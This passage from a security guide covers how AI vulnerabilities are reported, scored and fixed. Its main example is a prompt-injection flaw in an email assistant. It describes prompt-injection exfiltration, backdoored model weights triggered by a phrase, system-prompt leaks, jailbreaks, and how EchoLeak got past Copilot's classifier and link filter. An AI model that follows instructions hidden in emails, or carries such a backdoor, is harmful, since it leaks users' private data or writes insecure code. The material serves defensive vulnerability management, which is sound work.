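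A customer's jailbreak normally shouldn't get a CVE identifier, because the customer was already allowed to use the model and has gained no further access. If the jailbreak evaded a content filter, rule 4.1.6 also applies, because such filters are inherently imperfect. The rule fits less well when the jailbreak overcomes the model's training, because training isn't clearly a "detection or exploit mitigation" technique.

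A jailbreak could arguably count as a vulnerability if the developer has a written policy that its model must never help to build weapons, because the rules count any violation of a security policy as a security impact. If the developer itself calls the jailbreak a vulnerability, CNAs should agree. But developers don't usually define their scope that way. OpenAI's CNA policy (2025) covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, its data or the software it distributes, and a forbidden answer by itself doesn't compromise any of these.

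Small changes in the facts can reverse the decision. If a programming error makes the filter skip every message longer than a certain length, that is a specific implementation vulnerability and should get an identifier. A prompt that reveals restricted information should also get one, even if the information seems minor. In November 2026, the security company VulnCheck assigned CVE-2026-126767 to a flaw that let users of OpsTree's REMS, a monitoring product, read the chat assistant's hidden system prompt.

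A finding can be harmful even if it doesn't get a CVE. A jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon could do far more damage than a leaked system prompt, but only the leak clearly fits the CVE rules. The developer should handle the jailbreak as a serious flaw through its safety process.

### Case 4: a published model with a backdoor

A company publishes a language model that anyone can download. Someone tampers with the weights, and the model writes insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase.

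A model file with a backdoor that makes it write insecure code should get a CVE identifier, because everyone who downloaded the file needs to know and can replace it. Rule 4.1.8 permits an identifier in this case but doesn't require one. The record should include the file's cryptographic hash, since copies may have different names. The finder's evidence should include the trigger phrase and the results of repeated trials with and without it, preferably compared with a clean copy of the model. A few examples of bad code would not be enough, because models also write insecure code by accident.

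The answer is different if researchers publish a model with a backdoor for teaching or experiments, because the rules forbid assigning it a CVE identifier. It is also different if a criminal creates a malicious model from scratch and uploads it under an attractive name. That model is closer to ordinary malware, and the hosting site should remove it. The rules are less clear about such a model than about a malicious program, because they refer to malicious "code" and a model's weights are not code in the usual sense.

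The CVE rules are also unclear about copies of a backdoored model that other developers have fine-tuned. Products that share vulnerable code must share an identifier, but no rule covers whether altered weights count as the same code. The sensible course is to use one identifier and list the derived models in which tests have found the backdoor, so users can see that the problem has a common source.

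### Findings that get no identifier

A finder can contest a CNA's refusal to assign a CVE identifier. If the vulnerability is already public and the CNA with the first opportunity to assign refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a more senior body in the programme, called a Root, must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root decides that one does, it must direct another CNA to assign an identifier. If the vulnerability isn't public, the finder has to use the formal dispute procedure when the CNA denies that there is a vulnerability, but can ask a CNA of last resort when the CNA agrees that there is one and chooses not to assign an identifier.

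Version 4.2.0 also added a requirement that every CNA offer a way to request an identifier without conditions that would prevent its assignment or the publication of the record. A CNA that doesn't offer this loses its right to decide first. The requirement matters for AI developers that are CNAs and take reports through programmes with non-disclosure agreements.

When asking for a review, the finder should describe the access an attacker gains and cite the relevant rule by number. A reviewer is more likely to refuse if the finder writes "the model ignored its instructions" than if the finder describes a security impact, such as "an outsider can read private issues."

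Some findings will still have no CVE identifier, but they can have another kind. CERT/CC numbers its own vulnerability notes, including the one on gradient descent, and some of these notes cover problems outside the scope of CVE. Companies that sell scanners also have private numbering systems. Mend's documentation, *Risks in AI Models*, describes one prefix that Mend often uses for vulnerabilities without a CVE identifier and another for malicious packages. Other companies' scanners may not recognise these identifiers.

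*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes a separate AI vulnerability database, paired with an "AI bill of materials". This structured record of each model could help companies find out whether a flaw affects them. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues that new standards will spread fastest if they use existing cybersecurity infrastructure, and supports a US centre for sharing information about threats to AI. A separate database could accept jailbreaks and other findings that CVE excludes, but it would help only customers whose tools or staff check it.

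Until there is a shared system, a developer should give every accepted finding its own number, keep the test that reproduces it and tell affected customers directly. Acquirers should ask for the list of these findings as well as the CVE records. A contract that requires a supplier to fix "all known CVEs" would cover the GitLab flaw but not the jailbreak.

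## Checking reports and rating their severity

The company that sells the email assistant now has a report of 12 successes in 200 attempts. Before its engineers work on a fix, someone has to do what security teams call triage: confirm the failure, find which part of the system causes it, check whether the company already knows about it, and decide how soon to act.

### Reproducing a failure that comes and goes

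The quickest check is to look up the finder's session identifiers in the company's logs and see whether the assistant sent the messages. If it did, the failure is real, even if later tests don't reproduce it. Staff should also save the full text that the software passed to the model so they can use it in those tests.

An engineer should then repeat the attack. The finder's summary request worked 11 times in 100, and at that rate the engineer needs 26 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The team should set the number of attempts in advance, because the engineer may be tempted to stop after five failures. Even 26 failures don't disprove the report, because the model may have changed since the finder's test, or the engineer's mailbox may differ from hers in a way that affects the attack.

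If the model producer still offers the version that was running on 1 December, the engineer can test both versions. No successes in 100 attempts on the new version would be good evidence that the update reduced the rate, but chance could easily explain a drop from 11 successes to 5.

### Finding the layer at fault

The PDF viewer's engineers traced the crash to one function. The assistant's engineers have to compare runs in which they change one part of the system and leave the rest alone. Starting from the saved input of a successful attack, they could try these tests:

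- Send the input to the model by itself, without the company's filters. If the model still writes the command to forward the message, other products that use it may have the same problem, and the model producer needs to know.
- Change how the software marks the email as untrusted text. If the success rate falls sharply, the way the company builds its prompts is part of the cause.
- Give the mail software a ready-made command to send the accounts to an outside address, with no model involved. If the message goes out, nothing checks what the model asks for. This test gives the same result every time.

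If all three point to a fault, the company should send the model producer the results of the first test and start work on the missing check, which it can add itself.

### Recognising duplicates

Two crash reports about a PDF viewer are duplicates if they trace back to the same function. Prompt injections are harder to match because emails with different wording may exploit the same missing check. Nearly identical emails may also need different fixes. For example, one might make an AI assistant forward a message containing private data, and the other might make it display an image whose web address contains the same data. A check on outgoing mail would stop only the forwarding.

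To decide whether two attacks exploit the same vulnerability, the company can check whether one change would stop both. It can save every accepted attack, apply the proposed fix in a test environment and rerun them all. Any that still work need their own entries. The CVE rules use a similar test, based on whether two vulnerabilities can be fixed independently.

Closing a report as a duplicate can cost the finder money. Microsoft, for instance, typically pays nothing for publicly disclosed flaws that it or the wider security community already knows about. The company should therefore tell the finder when the earlier report arrived. It should also keep the new evidence, because the second finder may have a more reliable attack or may have tested a different model.

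### Scoring the email assistant with CVSS

Most vendors rate severity with CVSS, which belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident response teams. Version 3.1 has eight basic questions. These are the answers for the email assistant, with the numbers that CVSS assigns to them:

| Question | Answer | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network: the attacker can be anywhere | 0.85 |
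| Attack complexity (AC) | Low or high | 0.77 or 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None: the attacker needs no account | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None: the user clicks on nothing | 0.85 |
| Scope | Unchanged: the harm stays within the assistant and its data | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | None | 0 |
| Availability (A) | None | 0 |

With unchanged scope, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

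Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI ≈ 3.89 if complexity is low, or 2.22 if it is high

The flaw scores 7.5 with low complexity, which puts it in the "high" severity band (starting at 7.0), and 5.9 with high complexity, which puts it in the "medium" band. If the company promises to fix high-severity flaws within 30 days and medium ones within 90, rating the complexity as high gives it 60 more days.

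Some of the other answers are also debatable. The attack works only after the user asks for a summary, and a strict scorer might count that request as user interaction, which would lower the scores to 6.5 and 5.3. The finder obtained only one message, but confidentiality is still rated "high" because FIRST tells scorers to assume the reasonable worst case, and company accounts are sensitive enough to justify that rating.

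### Where the success rate goes

CVSS has no field for how often an attack succeeds. The closest is attack complexity. According to the definition reproduced in Google Cloud's developer documentation, complexity is low if the attacker "can expect repeatable success" and high if the attack depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control, so that it can't succeed at will and takes measurable effort.

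An attack that works 6 per cent of the time partly fits both descriptions. The attacker can't make any particular email succeed, which suggests high complexity. But sending the email again takes almost no effort, and with enough emails the attacker can expect to succeed. The closest case in ordinary software is a race condition, a bug that appears only when two operations happen in a particular order. FIRST lists repeated attempts to win a race among its examples of high complexity. Version 2 of CVSS might have suited the email attack better. According to the definitions that CERT/CC has collected, it had a "medium" level for "somewhat specialized" conditions, whereas version 3 has only low and high.

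Version 4.0 covers the problem under a new question, attack requirements. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification for that version, sets the answer to "present" if an attacker may have to launch the attack several times against one target. The email flaw scores 8.2 with that answer and 8.7 without it, both rated "high". Because it accounts for repeated attempts, version 4.0 is the better choice for attacks that depend on chance, but it still gives the same score to an attack that works half the time and one that works once in 1,000 attempts.

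FIRST intends the basic questions to capture characteristics of a vulnerability that don't change over time. A prompt injection's success rate does change, so a company should publish it next to the score, with the details of the test, and state how it interpreted complexity. "Low" complexity is the more sensible rating for an attack that takes almost no effort to repeat. If a 6 per cent success rate held across mailboxes, an attacker who sent one email to each of 1,000 users would receive private messages from about 60 of them.

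Many CVE listings also show a percentage from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that someone will exploit the vulnerability in the next 30 days. Readers could mistake this percentage for the share of exploit attempts that succeed.

### Alternatives to CVSS

There are three main alternatives for AI products. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which CERT/CC developed, uses a decision tree to recommend how urgently to act. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, has a scoring system for AI agents, now at version 0.8. Vendors such as Microsoft also have their own severity tables. They give quite different results for the email assistant:

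| System | What it measures | Result for the email flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 | Technical severity | 5.9 or 7.5 |
| CVSS 4.0 | Technical severity | 8.2 or 8.7 |
| SSVC, as CISA uses it | How soon an organisation should act | "Track", or "Attend" where the product is essential |
| OWASP | Technical severity plus the agent's abilities | 9.1 or 9.3 without safeguards |
| Microsoft's table | Harm to another user, and whether the user must click | Critical |

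SSVC bases the decision on whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, whether it gives them partial or total control, and how much the affected organisation and the public depend on the product. CISA's decision tree has four outcomes, in rising order of urgency: Track, Track*, Attend and Act. While the email flaw is secret, most organisations would only track it and fix it in the normal course of work. If criminals began using it, the outcome would rise to at least Attend. This suits an acquirer deciding how soon to act. It doesn't solve the problem of chance, though, because scorers must decide whether an attacker can automate the attack "reliably", which is the same judgement they face with attack complexity.

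OWASP starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and adds part of the remaining distance to 10. The size of the addition depends on ten characteristics of the agent, such as autonomy, access to tools and memory. The assessor gives each one 0, 0.5 or 1:

Score = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten ÷ 10) × threat] × mitigation

The threat value is 0.97 by default. The mitigation value is 1 for weak safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. An assessor might give the email assistant a total of 5, with full marks for acting without approval, taking instructions in ordinary language and behaving unpredictably. A CVSS score of 8.7 would then become 9.3 with weak safeguards, 7.7 with partial ones and 6.3 with strong ones.

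OWASP's method is useful for showing when a product's design causes more of the risk than the flaw does. If the design adds a lot to the score, OWASP advises restricting the agent before patching the flaw. But the method treats chance inconsistently. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually change an assistant's goals. The attack takes trial and error, so OWASP rates its complexity as high, which lowers the CVSS score. OWASP then gives the agent the highest rating for unpredictability, which raises the final score.

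The scores also cluster at the top. OWASP's ten worked examples range from 2.1 to 9.4 under CVSS, and three are in the "critical" band. After the additions, they range from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven are critical. All ten assume weak safeguards, so real products might score lower. But a scale that rates most reports critical would be little help to a team sorting 50 of them. OWASP warns against ranking findings by decimals within a band, and is working on a version of SSVC for agents, to be used alongside the scores.

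Microsoft's table is much simpler. A prompt injection that takes another user's data or acts on that user's behalf is Critical if it needs no click, and Important if it needs one or more. The security team also considers how easy the attack is, so a low success rate could lower the rating, but the table gives no thresholds. For attacks on privacy, severity depends on how confidential the data is. For example, inferring sensitive details from confidential training data is Important, while doing the same with public data is Low. Microsoft doesn't rate the severity of jailbreaks and other content problems, and only decides whether they are in scope. It doesn't consider extracting a system prompt a vulnerability, although VulnCheck gave a CVE identifier to that kind of leak in another company's product.

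### Whether scorers agree

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good test because it closely resembles the flaw in the email assistant. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists ratings of EchoLeak from three organisations. Microsoft scored it 9.3, which is critical. NIST's analysts scored it 7.5, using the same answers as the low-complexity version of the email flaw. CISA's SSVC assessment listed no exploitation, an automatable attack and total technical impact.

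Microsoft and NIST agreed that the attack's complexity was low and that the user didn't have to do anything. Unlike NIST, Microsoft counted a slight loss of integrity, which alone would have raised NIST's score to 8.2. Microsoft also judged that the attack reached beyond the vulnerable component, which accounts for the rest of the difference between their scores. It is hard to say who was right, because CVSS doesn't define where an assistant ends and the mailbox it reads begins.

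Even one company's ratings can differ between scales. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787 — Microsoft 365 Copilot BizChat Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) lists another Copilot flaw with a CVSS score of 7.5 and a Microsoft severity of Critical. STAR Labs (2026) lists a Copilot flaw from March 2026 that requires some user action, with a CVSS score of 7.1 and a Microsoft severity of only Important. Both scores fall in the same CVSS band, so a customer who sorts updates by CVSS score would miss a distinction that Microsoft considers significant.

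Scorers disagree about ordinary software too. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Trend Micro, Inc. as of 09/05/2025* (2025) compares the security company's answers with those of NIST's analysts. They matched on 183 of 232 answers (78.9 per cent), leaving between one and two disagreements per record on average. The scoring equation seems to be less of a problem. NIST (2022) found that the version 3 equation closely, though not perfectly, reflects the expert opinion of the people who maintain CVSS.

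Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) make a broader criticism in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*. They rated 56 published attacks on language models, eight of each of seven types, with CVSS, SSVC and two older systems. The scores hardly varied between attacks, and they concluded that such systems, especially those with fixed answers, are poorly suited to these attacks.

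The study's method weakens this evidence. Three language models supplied the ratings. The researchers averaged them, which tends to hide differences, and then reviewed the results. To check the method, they compared the models' answers with the official ones for nine older CVE records. All the CVSS answers matched for seven of the records, but the official scores may have been in the models' training data. For eight of the nine, at least one SSVC answer differed. The study also rated attack techniques in general, although severity depends largely on the product.

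### Reports of bugs found by AI

The people who triage reports about AI systems often also handle reports about ordinary software, where AI tools now find large numbers of bugs. The CVE Program held an online forum on the subject on 30 July 2026, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. In the forum's survey, some participants described at least ten times as many reports as before. They also described duplicates, false positives and exhausted staff. Several noted that obviously bad AI-written reports were disappearing, but that wrong reports now often looked professional and took longer to reject.

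Volunteers who maintain open-source software have the least capacity to handle reports. Stig Palmquist, who works with a network for Perl software, told the forum that the length of AI-written reports can make real findings harder to assess. Large companies have other difficulties. Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said it is hard to identify the right product or engineering team when many findings arrive at once. Ken Williams of Broadcom said companies may find a bug themselves and then have outsiders report it months later.

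Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that language models tend to exaggerate severity when asked directly for a score, and may do better if they answer each CVSS question against its definition. A triage team that receives an AI-written report should therefore ignore the overall score and check the individual answers.

In a forum talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued against alarm. He said that CVE exists to name vulnerabilities, and that its list is growing partly because more organisations report what they find. He would measure exploitation and repairs instead of counting records, because only a small fraction need urgent action. His colleague Ben Edwards found signs of recent growth in the publication data but cautioned against relying on anecdotes, since people still have to review a finding before it becomes a CVE record.

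Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) urges companies to prepare for a surge, but one of its figures fits Gamblin's argument. It reports that Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser with Anthropic's Mythos model, but that only three warranted CVE identifiers. Gamblin is probably right that the catalogue's growth is a poor measure of danger, but triage staff still have to read the reports before they know which ones matter. The forum's survey covered people who chose to attend, and the organisers treated it as a trial run, so it is better evidence of what the strain consists of than of how widespread it is.

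### The pilot for frontier AI companies

The companies that build the most capable models can find bugs in other people's software faster than anyone else. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let them assign identifiers to the bugs they find, for a six-month trial. In return, they must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, and check for duplicates. They should also propose a fix where feasible, unless the maintainer has said proposed fixes are unwelcome.

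A participant may not assign an identifier for a product whose supplier is a CNA. It must tell other suppliers that they can choose a CNA themselves, and it may assign the identifier and publish the record after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so. Three days is very little time for a volunteer who looks at the project at weekends. The 72-hour rule doesn't require a company to wait longer, but a responsible one often would, because the pilot separately requires participants to notify maintainers before disclosure and to minimise the time users are exposed without a fix.

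The pilot also recommends adding an SSVC analysis to each record where practical, because few CNAs provide one and customers need help choosing among so many records. Participants must not assign an identifier if untrusted input could reach the bug only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation. Following this rule should remove some of the findings that waste maintainers' time.

### NIST's database after April 2026

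NIST's analysts used to aim to add details to every CVE record in the National Vulnerability Database, a process NIST calls enrichment. NIST (2026) announced on 15 April that it would enrich only priority records. Submissions had grown by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. Analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," Harold Booth, the first author of SP 800-218A, told a conference on the day of the announcement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

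NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* lists three groups that have priority:

- vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to have exploited, which NIST aims to enrich within one business day
- vulnerabilities in software that the federal government uses
- vulnerabilities in "critical software", a category from a 2021 executive order that includes programs with elevated privileges or direct access to computing resources

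Other records still appear in the database, labeled "Lowest Priority". NIST has also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a record, but staff will do so only as resources allow.

None of the criteria mentions AI. Microsoft 365 Copilot would qualify if federal agencies use it, and an agent that administers servers might count as critical software. A small company's email assistant would probably not qualify unless a federal agency bought it or criminals attacked it. If it didn't qualify, its CVE record would contain only what the CNA had entered. If the CNA hadn't listed the affected products in machine-readable form, many scanners would fail to match the record to a customer's software.

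NIST has also stopped routinely scoring records that already have a score from the CNA. It scored EchoLeak under the old policy, but a similar flaw today might have only the vendor's 9.3. A vendor that prefers a quiet disclosure could also understate the severity by choosing high complexity and publishing a 5.9, without anyone at NIST checking it. Customers should read the individual CVSS answers as well as the total, and can ask NIST for a separate score if an answer looks wrong.

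## Fixing the flaw and publishing it

Engineers at the company that sells the email assistant have traced the leak to a missing check on outgoing mail. For an ordinary product, the company would next release a patch and publish an advisory. Here it has several possible remedies, but most would make the attack less common without stopping it entirely.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it stops | What it costs | What stays exposed |
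|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the permission to send mail | Every attack in which the assistant sends a message | A feature that customers paid for | Other ways out, such as images in answers, and misleading summaries |
| Check recipients in code | Messages to addresses the user hasn't approved | Extra clicks and some delayed mail | Messages to approved addresses, including any that an attacker has taken over |
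| Filter incoming text | Hostile emails that the filter recognises | Some harmless emails missing from summaries | Reworded emails |
| Filter the model's output | Leaks in forms that the filter recognises | Some legitimate links and text | Leaks in other forms |
| Retrain the model | Some attacks, in every product that moves to the new version | Time, money and perhaps worse results on other tasks | New attacks, and products still using the old version |
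| Withdraw the model | Flaws peculiar to that model | The whole feature, or a switch to a weaker model | Weaknesses that the replacement shares |

The company can restrict permissions or check recipients by itself, within days, because both are changes to ordinary software. Amazon used a similar remedy for a data leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q. It stopped displaying links in the assistant's answers, according to *Trust No AI* (2024), a paper on prompt injection. An attacker could presumably still make the model write a link, but users could no longer click on it.

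In a blog post on the Copilot flaw EchoLeak, the programmer Simon Willison names three conditions that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. An email assistant has to read private mail, and anyone can write to its user, so the company can only restrict the third condition. To do that, it has to find every way the assistant can send data out.

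Retraining is the only remedy in the table that changes how the model itself responds to hostile text, but the model producer decides whether and when to do it. Retraining may also leave part of the flaw unfixed. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned in *Securing AI* that patches for machine learning often have this problem, and can be expensive or make the system perform worse.

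### Why a filter lowers the rate and a patch can remove the defect

The patch for the PDF viewer rejects every font table longer than the space reserved for it. An engineer can read the new code and see that it will block any oversized table, including ones nobody has written yet.

Nobody has found an equally exact rule for hostile text. "Please send last month's accounts to our new auditor" is a normal request from the finance director and an attack from a stranger. A filter has to estimate from examples how likely a text is to be an attack. Wherever its developer sets the threshold, the filter will let some attacks through and block some harmless mail.

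If a filter catches nine in ten hostile emails and the rest succeed 6 per cent of the time, the overall success rate falls from 6 to 0.6 per cent. An attacker who writes to 1,000 users would then get private mail from about six of them instead of 60. But an attacker who buys a subscription to the assistant can test different wordings and send only emails that pass the filter, which could bring the rate back to 6 per cent. If the filter also blocks one harmless email in 1,000, a business that receives 50,000 emails a day will have about 50 missing from its summaries.

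Like the PDF patch, the recipient check is exact. It compares an address with a list, so the result doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the email or how the model interpreted it. The model is still open to prompt injection, but the check closes this leak. For this product, it makes sense to add the check first, then use filters and a better model to reduce the attacks that the check can't stop, such as emails that distort a summary.

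### Checking a fix with 300 attempts

If the fix is in code, engineers can test it without the model by telling the mail software to write to unapproved addresses and seeing whether it refuses. If the fix is a filter or a retrained model, they have to count how often it succeeds and fails. Cattell and colleagues consider this a basic difference from ordinary software, because a problem in a model has to pass a statistical threshold before it counts as a flaw. A claim that the flaw has been fixed also needs a threshold.

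Suppose the engineers repeat the reported attack 300 times on the new version and it never succeeds. The 3/n rule of thumb puts the true success rate below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The exact bound is the value of p at which 300 independent failures in a row would have a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

At the 11 per cent success rate the finder measured for summary requests, 300 failed attempts in a row would be practically impossible, so the fix clearly had an effect.

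A fix that blocks all 300 attempts may still not be good enough. If attacks still succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time, the fix would pass this test about 22 per cent of the time, and an attacker who wrote to 1,000 users would then succeed about five times. If even one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate rises to about 1.6 per cent.

The bound also covers only the attacks the engineers tried, under the test conditions. Running one email 300 times gives no information about a reworded version, and CAISI's hijacking tests showed how much difference new attacks can make. The company should use the 300 runs to confirm that the reported attack no longer works, then ask someone who knows how the fix works to try to bypass it.

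### NIST's proof about guardrails

On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Guardrails are the rules, filters and other controls that keep an AI system within its owner's policy. *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, a preprint by Vassilev (2025), first set out the proof. The magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the final version, Vassilev (2026), in May.

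The main theorem assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its owner has a policy that blocks some prompts and allows the rest. Vassilev models the guardrails as a checker, C, which receives a statement T and a proposed proof p. C(T, p) equals 1 exactly when T is true and C can verify p.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev puts the guardrails in the place of those rules and uses a later form of Gödel's theorem, published by Gregory Chaitin in 1974, which concerns the length of computer programs. The argument has five steps:

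1. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding a harmless opening.
2. Choose a number n, and let T be the statement "every program that prints the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. T is therefore true for infinitely many of the blocked prompts.
3. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs. It prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of T.
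4. This program is short. It consists of a fixed block of code and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. A value of one million, for example, takes 20 bits. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. If the program ever printed a prompt x, a program shorter than n bits would have printed x, although the checker had just verified that none could. The search must therefore never succeed. So T is true for infinitely many prompts, and the checker can't verify it for any of them.

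Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that doesn't follow from the proof. The statement the checker can't verify is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, and a filter doesn't need to know that length to block the prompt. Every x in the argument comes from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks. A policy of blocking everything is also finite, and no prompt can evade it. Such a system would be useless, but the theorem has no condition about usefulness that would exclude it.

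A second theorem covers real systems, which can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Its argument has the additional problem that it works only if n is larger than the search program, which contains the checker. If the checker is a large language model, it is normally far longer than any prompt the system can accept. T would then be false for every prompt, and there would be no unprovable truth to find.

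Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a limit closer to what a guardrail has to decide. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper has to judge from the code whether each one will ever perform a forbidden action. A program could search for a solution to a puzzle and perform the action only if it finds one, so it is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. No procedure can determine, for every puzzle, whether a solution exists. The gatekeeper can catch every violation by watching programs run, but it has no method for certifying all the safe ones.

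Pérez-Acle notes that the theorem concerns the worst case and gives no probability of harm. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficult cases came from deliberate design and were not typical. A gatekeeper also doesn't have to judge every program correctly, because it can work from a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. A list of approved recipients works similarly for the email assistant. It may hold back some harmless messages, but no one has to recognise a hostile email.

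NIST uses Vassilev's result to argue against treating security as a job that a developer can finish. If any fixed set of guardrails can fail, passing a test once isn't enough. NIST recommends three things instead:

- red teams that constantly look for new adversarial prompts
- regular updates that harden the guardrails against whatever the teams find
- preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds

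An updated set of guardrails is still finite, so by Vassilev's argument some attacks will always get through. The updates are meant to make new attacks take more resources to find than attackers have. The paper claims only that updating the policy with known attacks "may be effective".

This is good advice, but the long record of broken defences supports it better than the proof does. The proof doesn't give a success rate for any product, show how to find an attack, or imply that filters are useless. It also doesn't apply to remedies that work without recognising hostile text, such as leaving the function for sending messages out of the assistant's software so that no prompt can make it send one.

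### EchoLeak, from report to advisory

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is the best-documented case of a company fixing a flaw like the one in the email assistant. Researchers at the start-up Aim Security spent about three months working out how Microsoft 365 Copilot operates, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Copilot answers questions using an employee's mail, files and chats. In January 2025 the researchers found that a stranger could steal this material by sending the employee one email.

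*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the attack worked because several safeguards failed one after another. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed the email, which read like ordinary business correspondence addressed to a person. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email and follow its instructions. It then put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. A filter should have removed outside links but missed one way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that could pass the request on to the attacker's server. The data left as soon as the browser tried to display the image.

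| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aim finds the flaw and reports it privately to Microsoft |
| April 2025 | Microsoft reserves the CVE identifier on 9 April and attempts a first fix |
| May 2025 | Microsoft finds further problems related to the flaw, then deploys a fix on its servers |
| 11 June 2025 | Microsoft publishes an advisory and the CVE record, and Aim publishes its research |

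Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft's five-month response time was "on the (very) high side". He thought the delay was partly because the flaw was new, so it took time to involve the right teams and explain the problem to them. Aim waited for the complete fix before publishing.

Customers didn't have to install anything to fix the flaw. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reported that Microsoft had issued the advisory only for transparency. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3, and NIST scored it at 7.5. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

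The CVE record, which GCVE reproduces in full, gives customers little detail. It describes the flaw in one sentence, as "Ai command injection" that lets an attacker disclose information over a network. It doesn't give the dates when the service was affected, so an organisation can't tell how long its data was at risk. In November 2026 the GCVE listing also carried an EPSS estimate of a 7 per cent chance of exploitation within 30 days, although Microsoft had fixed the service 18 months earlier. An administrator who sorted vulnerabilities by that figure would put EchoLeak ahead of many that still needed attention.

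Microsoft could block parts of the attack because they exploited conventional flaws. Aim's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), describes the attack as a mixture of traditional vulnerabilities and prompt injection. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside content. They also recommend keeping outsiders' text strictly separate from internal documents, but accept that Copilot might then ignore relevant information. Gruss considers mixing trusted and untrusted text a basic design flaw that calls for either extra controls or a new design.

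Copilot's history supports him. *Trust No AI* describes an earlier flaw, reported to Microsoft in February 2024, in which a hostile email made Copilot put private data into a link. The victim had to click the link, whereas EchoLeak needed no click. Microsoft fixed the earlier flaw that July. On 9 October 2025, two more Copilot flaws that could disclose information became public, both with a score of 9.3. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists them in *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) and *CVE-2025-59286* (2025). These entries are too brief to show whether the flaws resembled EchoLeak, so they aren't evidence that the fix failed, but they do show that Copilot still had serious flaws after Microsoft fixed one route.

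### CERT/CC's lessons from coordination

Even Microsoft, which has one of the most experienced security response teams in the industry, needed time to find the right people. CERT/CC sees this lack of preparation mostly in other companies. Some are new or small and have no response team. Others have deep engineering experience but haven't yet adapted their quality checks to networked products.

CERT/CC's analysts also blame many flaws in AI systems on "naive threat models", meaning that developers underestimate how hostile the outside world will be. Developers make assumptions about attackers even if they never write them down. The email assistant's maker, for instance, built its product as though everyone who wrote to its users had good intentions. In such a case, the company should correct the assumption throughout the product as well as fix the reported leak.

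Outsiders can often observe only an AI system's inputs and outputs. CERT/CC points out that a determined attacker can overcome this obstacle, while the vendor may be unable to test its own product properly.

The hardest case is a flaw with no vendor, such as the one in gradient descent, where CERT/CC's coordinators had no one to ask for a patch.

### Shared flaws and downloaded models

Microsoft stopped the EchoLeak attack for every customer by changing its own servers. A flaw shared by several companies' models is harder to handle because the companies will finish their fixes at different times. Publishing details as soon as the first company finishes exposes the other companies' customers, but waiting for the last may leave customers unaware of the danger for months. Vassilev told NIST that when attackers find such a flaw in one company's system, someone usually exploits it in another before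 long.

A coordinator can help by setting a common date. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC can also issue vulnerability notes to reach tool vendors, companies that build on the affected models, and users. A common date works best when each company has at least a temporary measure, such as switching off a feature, to apply before then.

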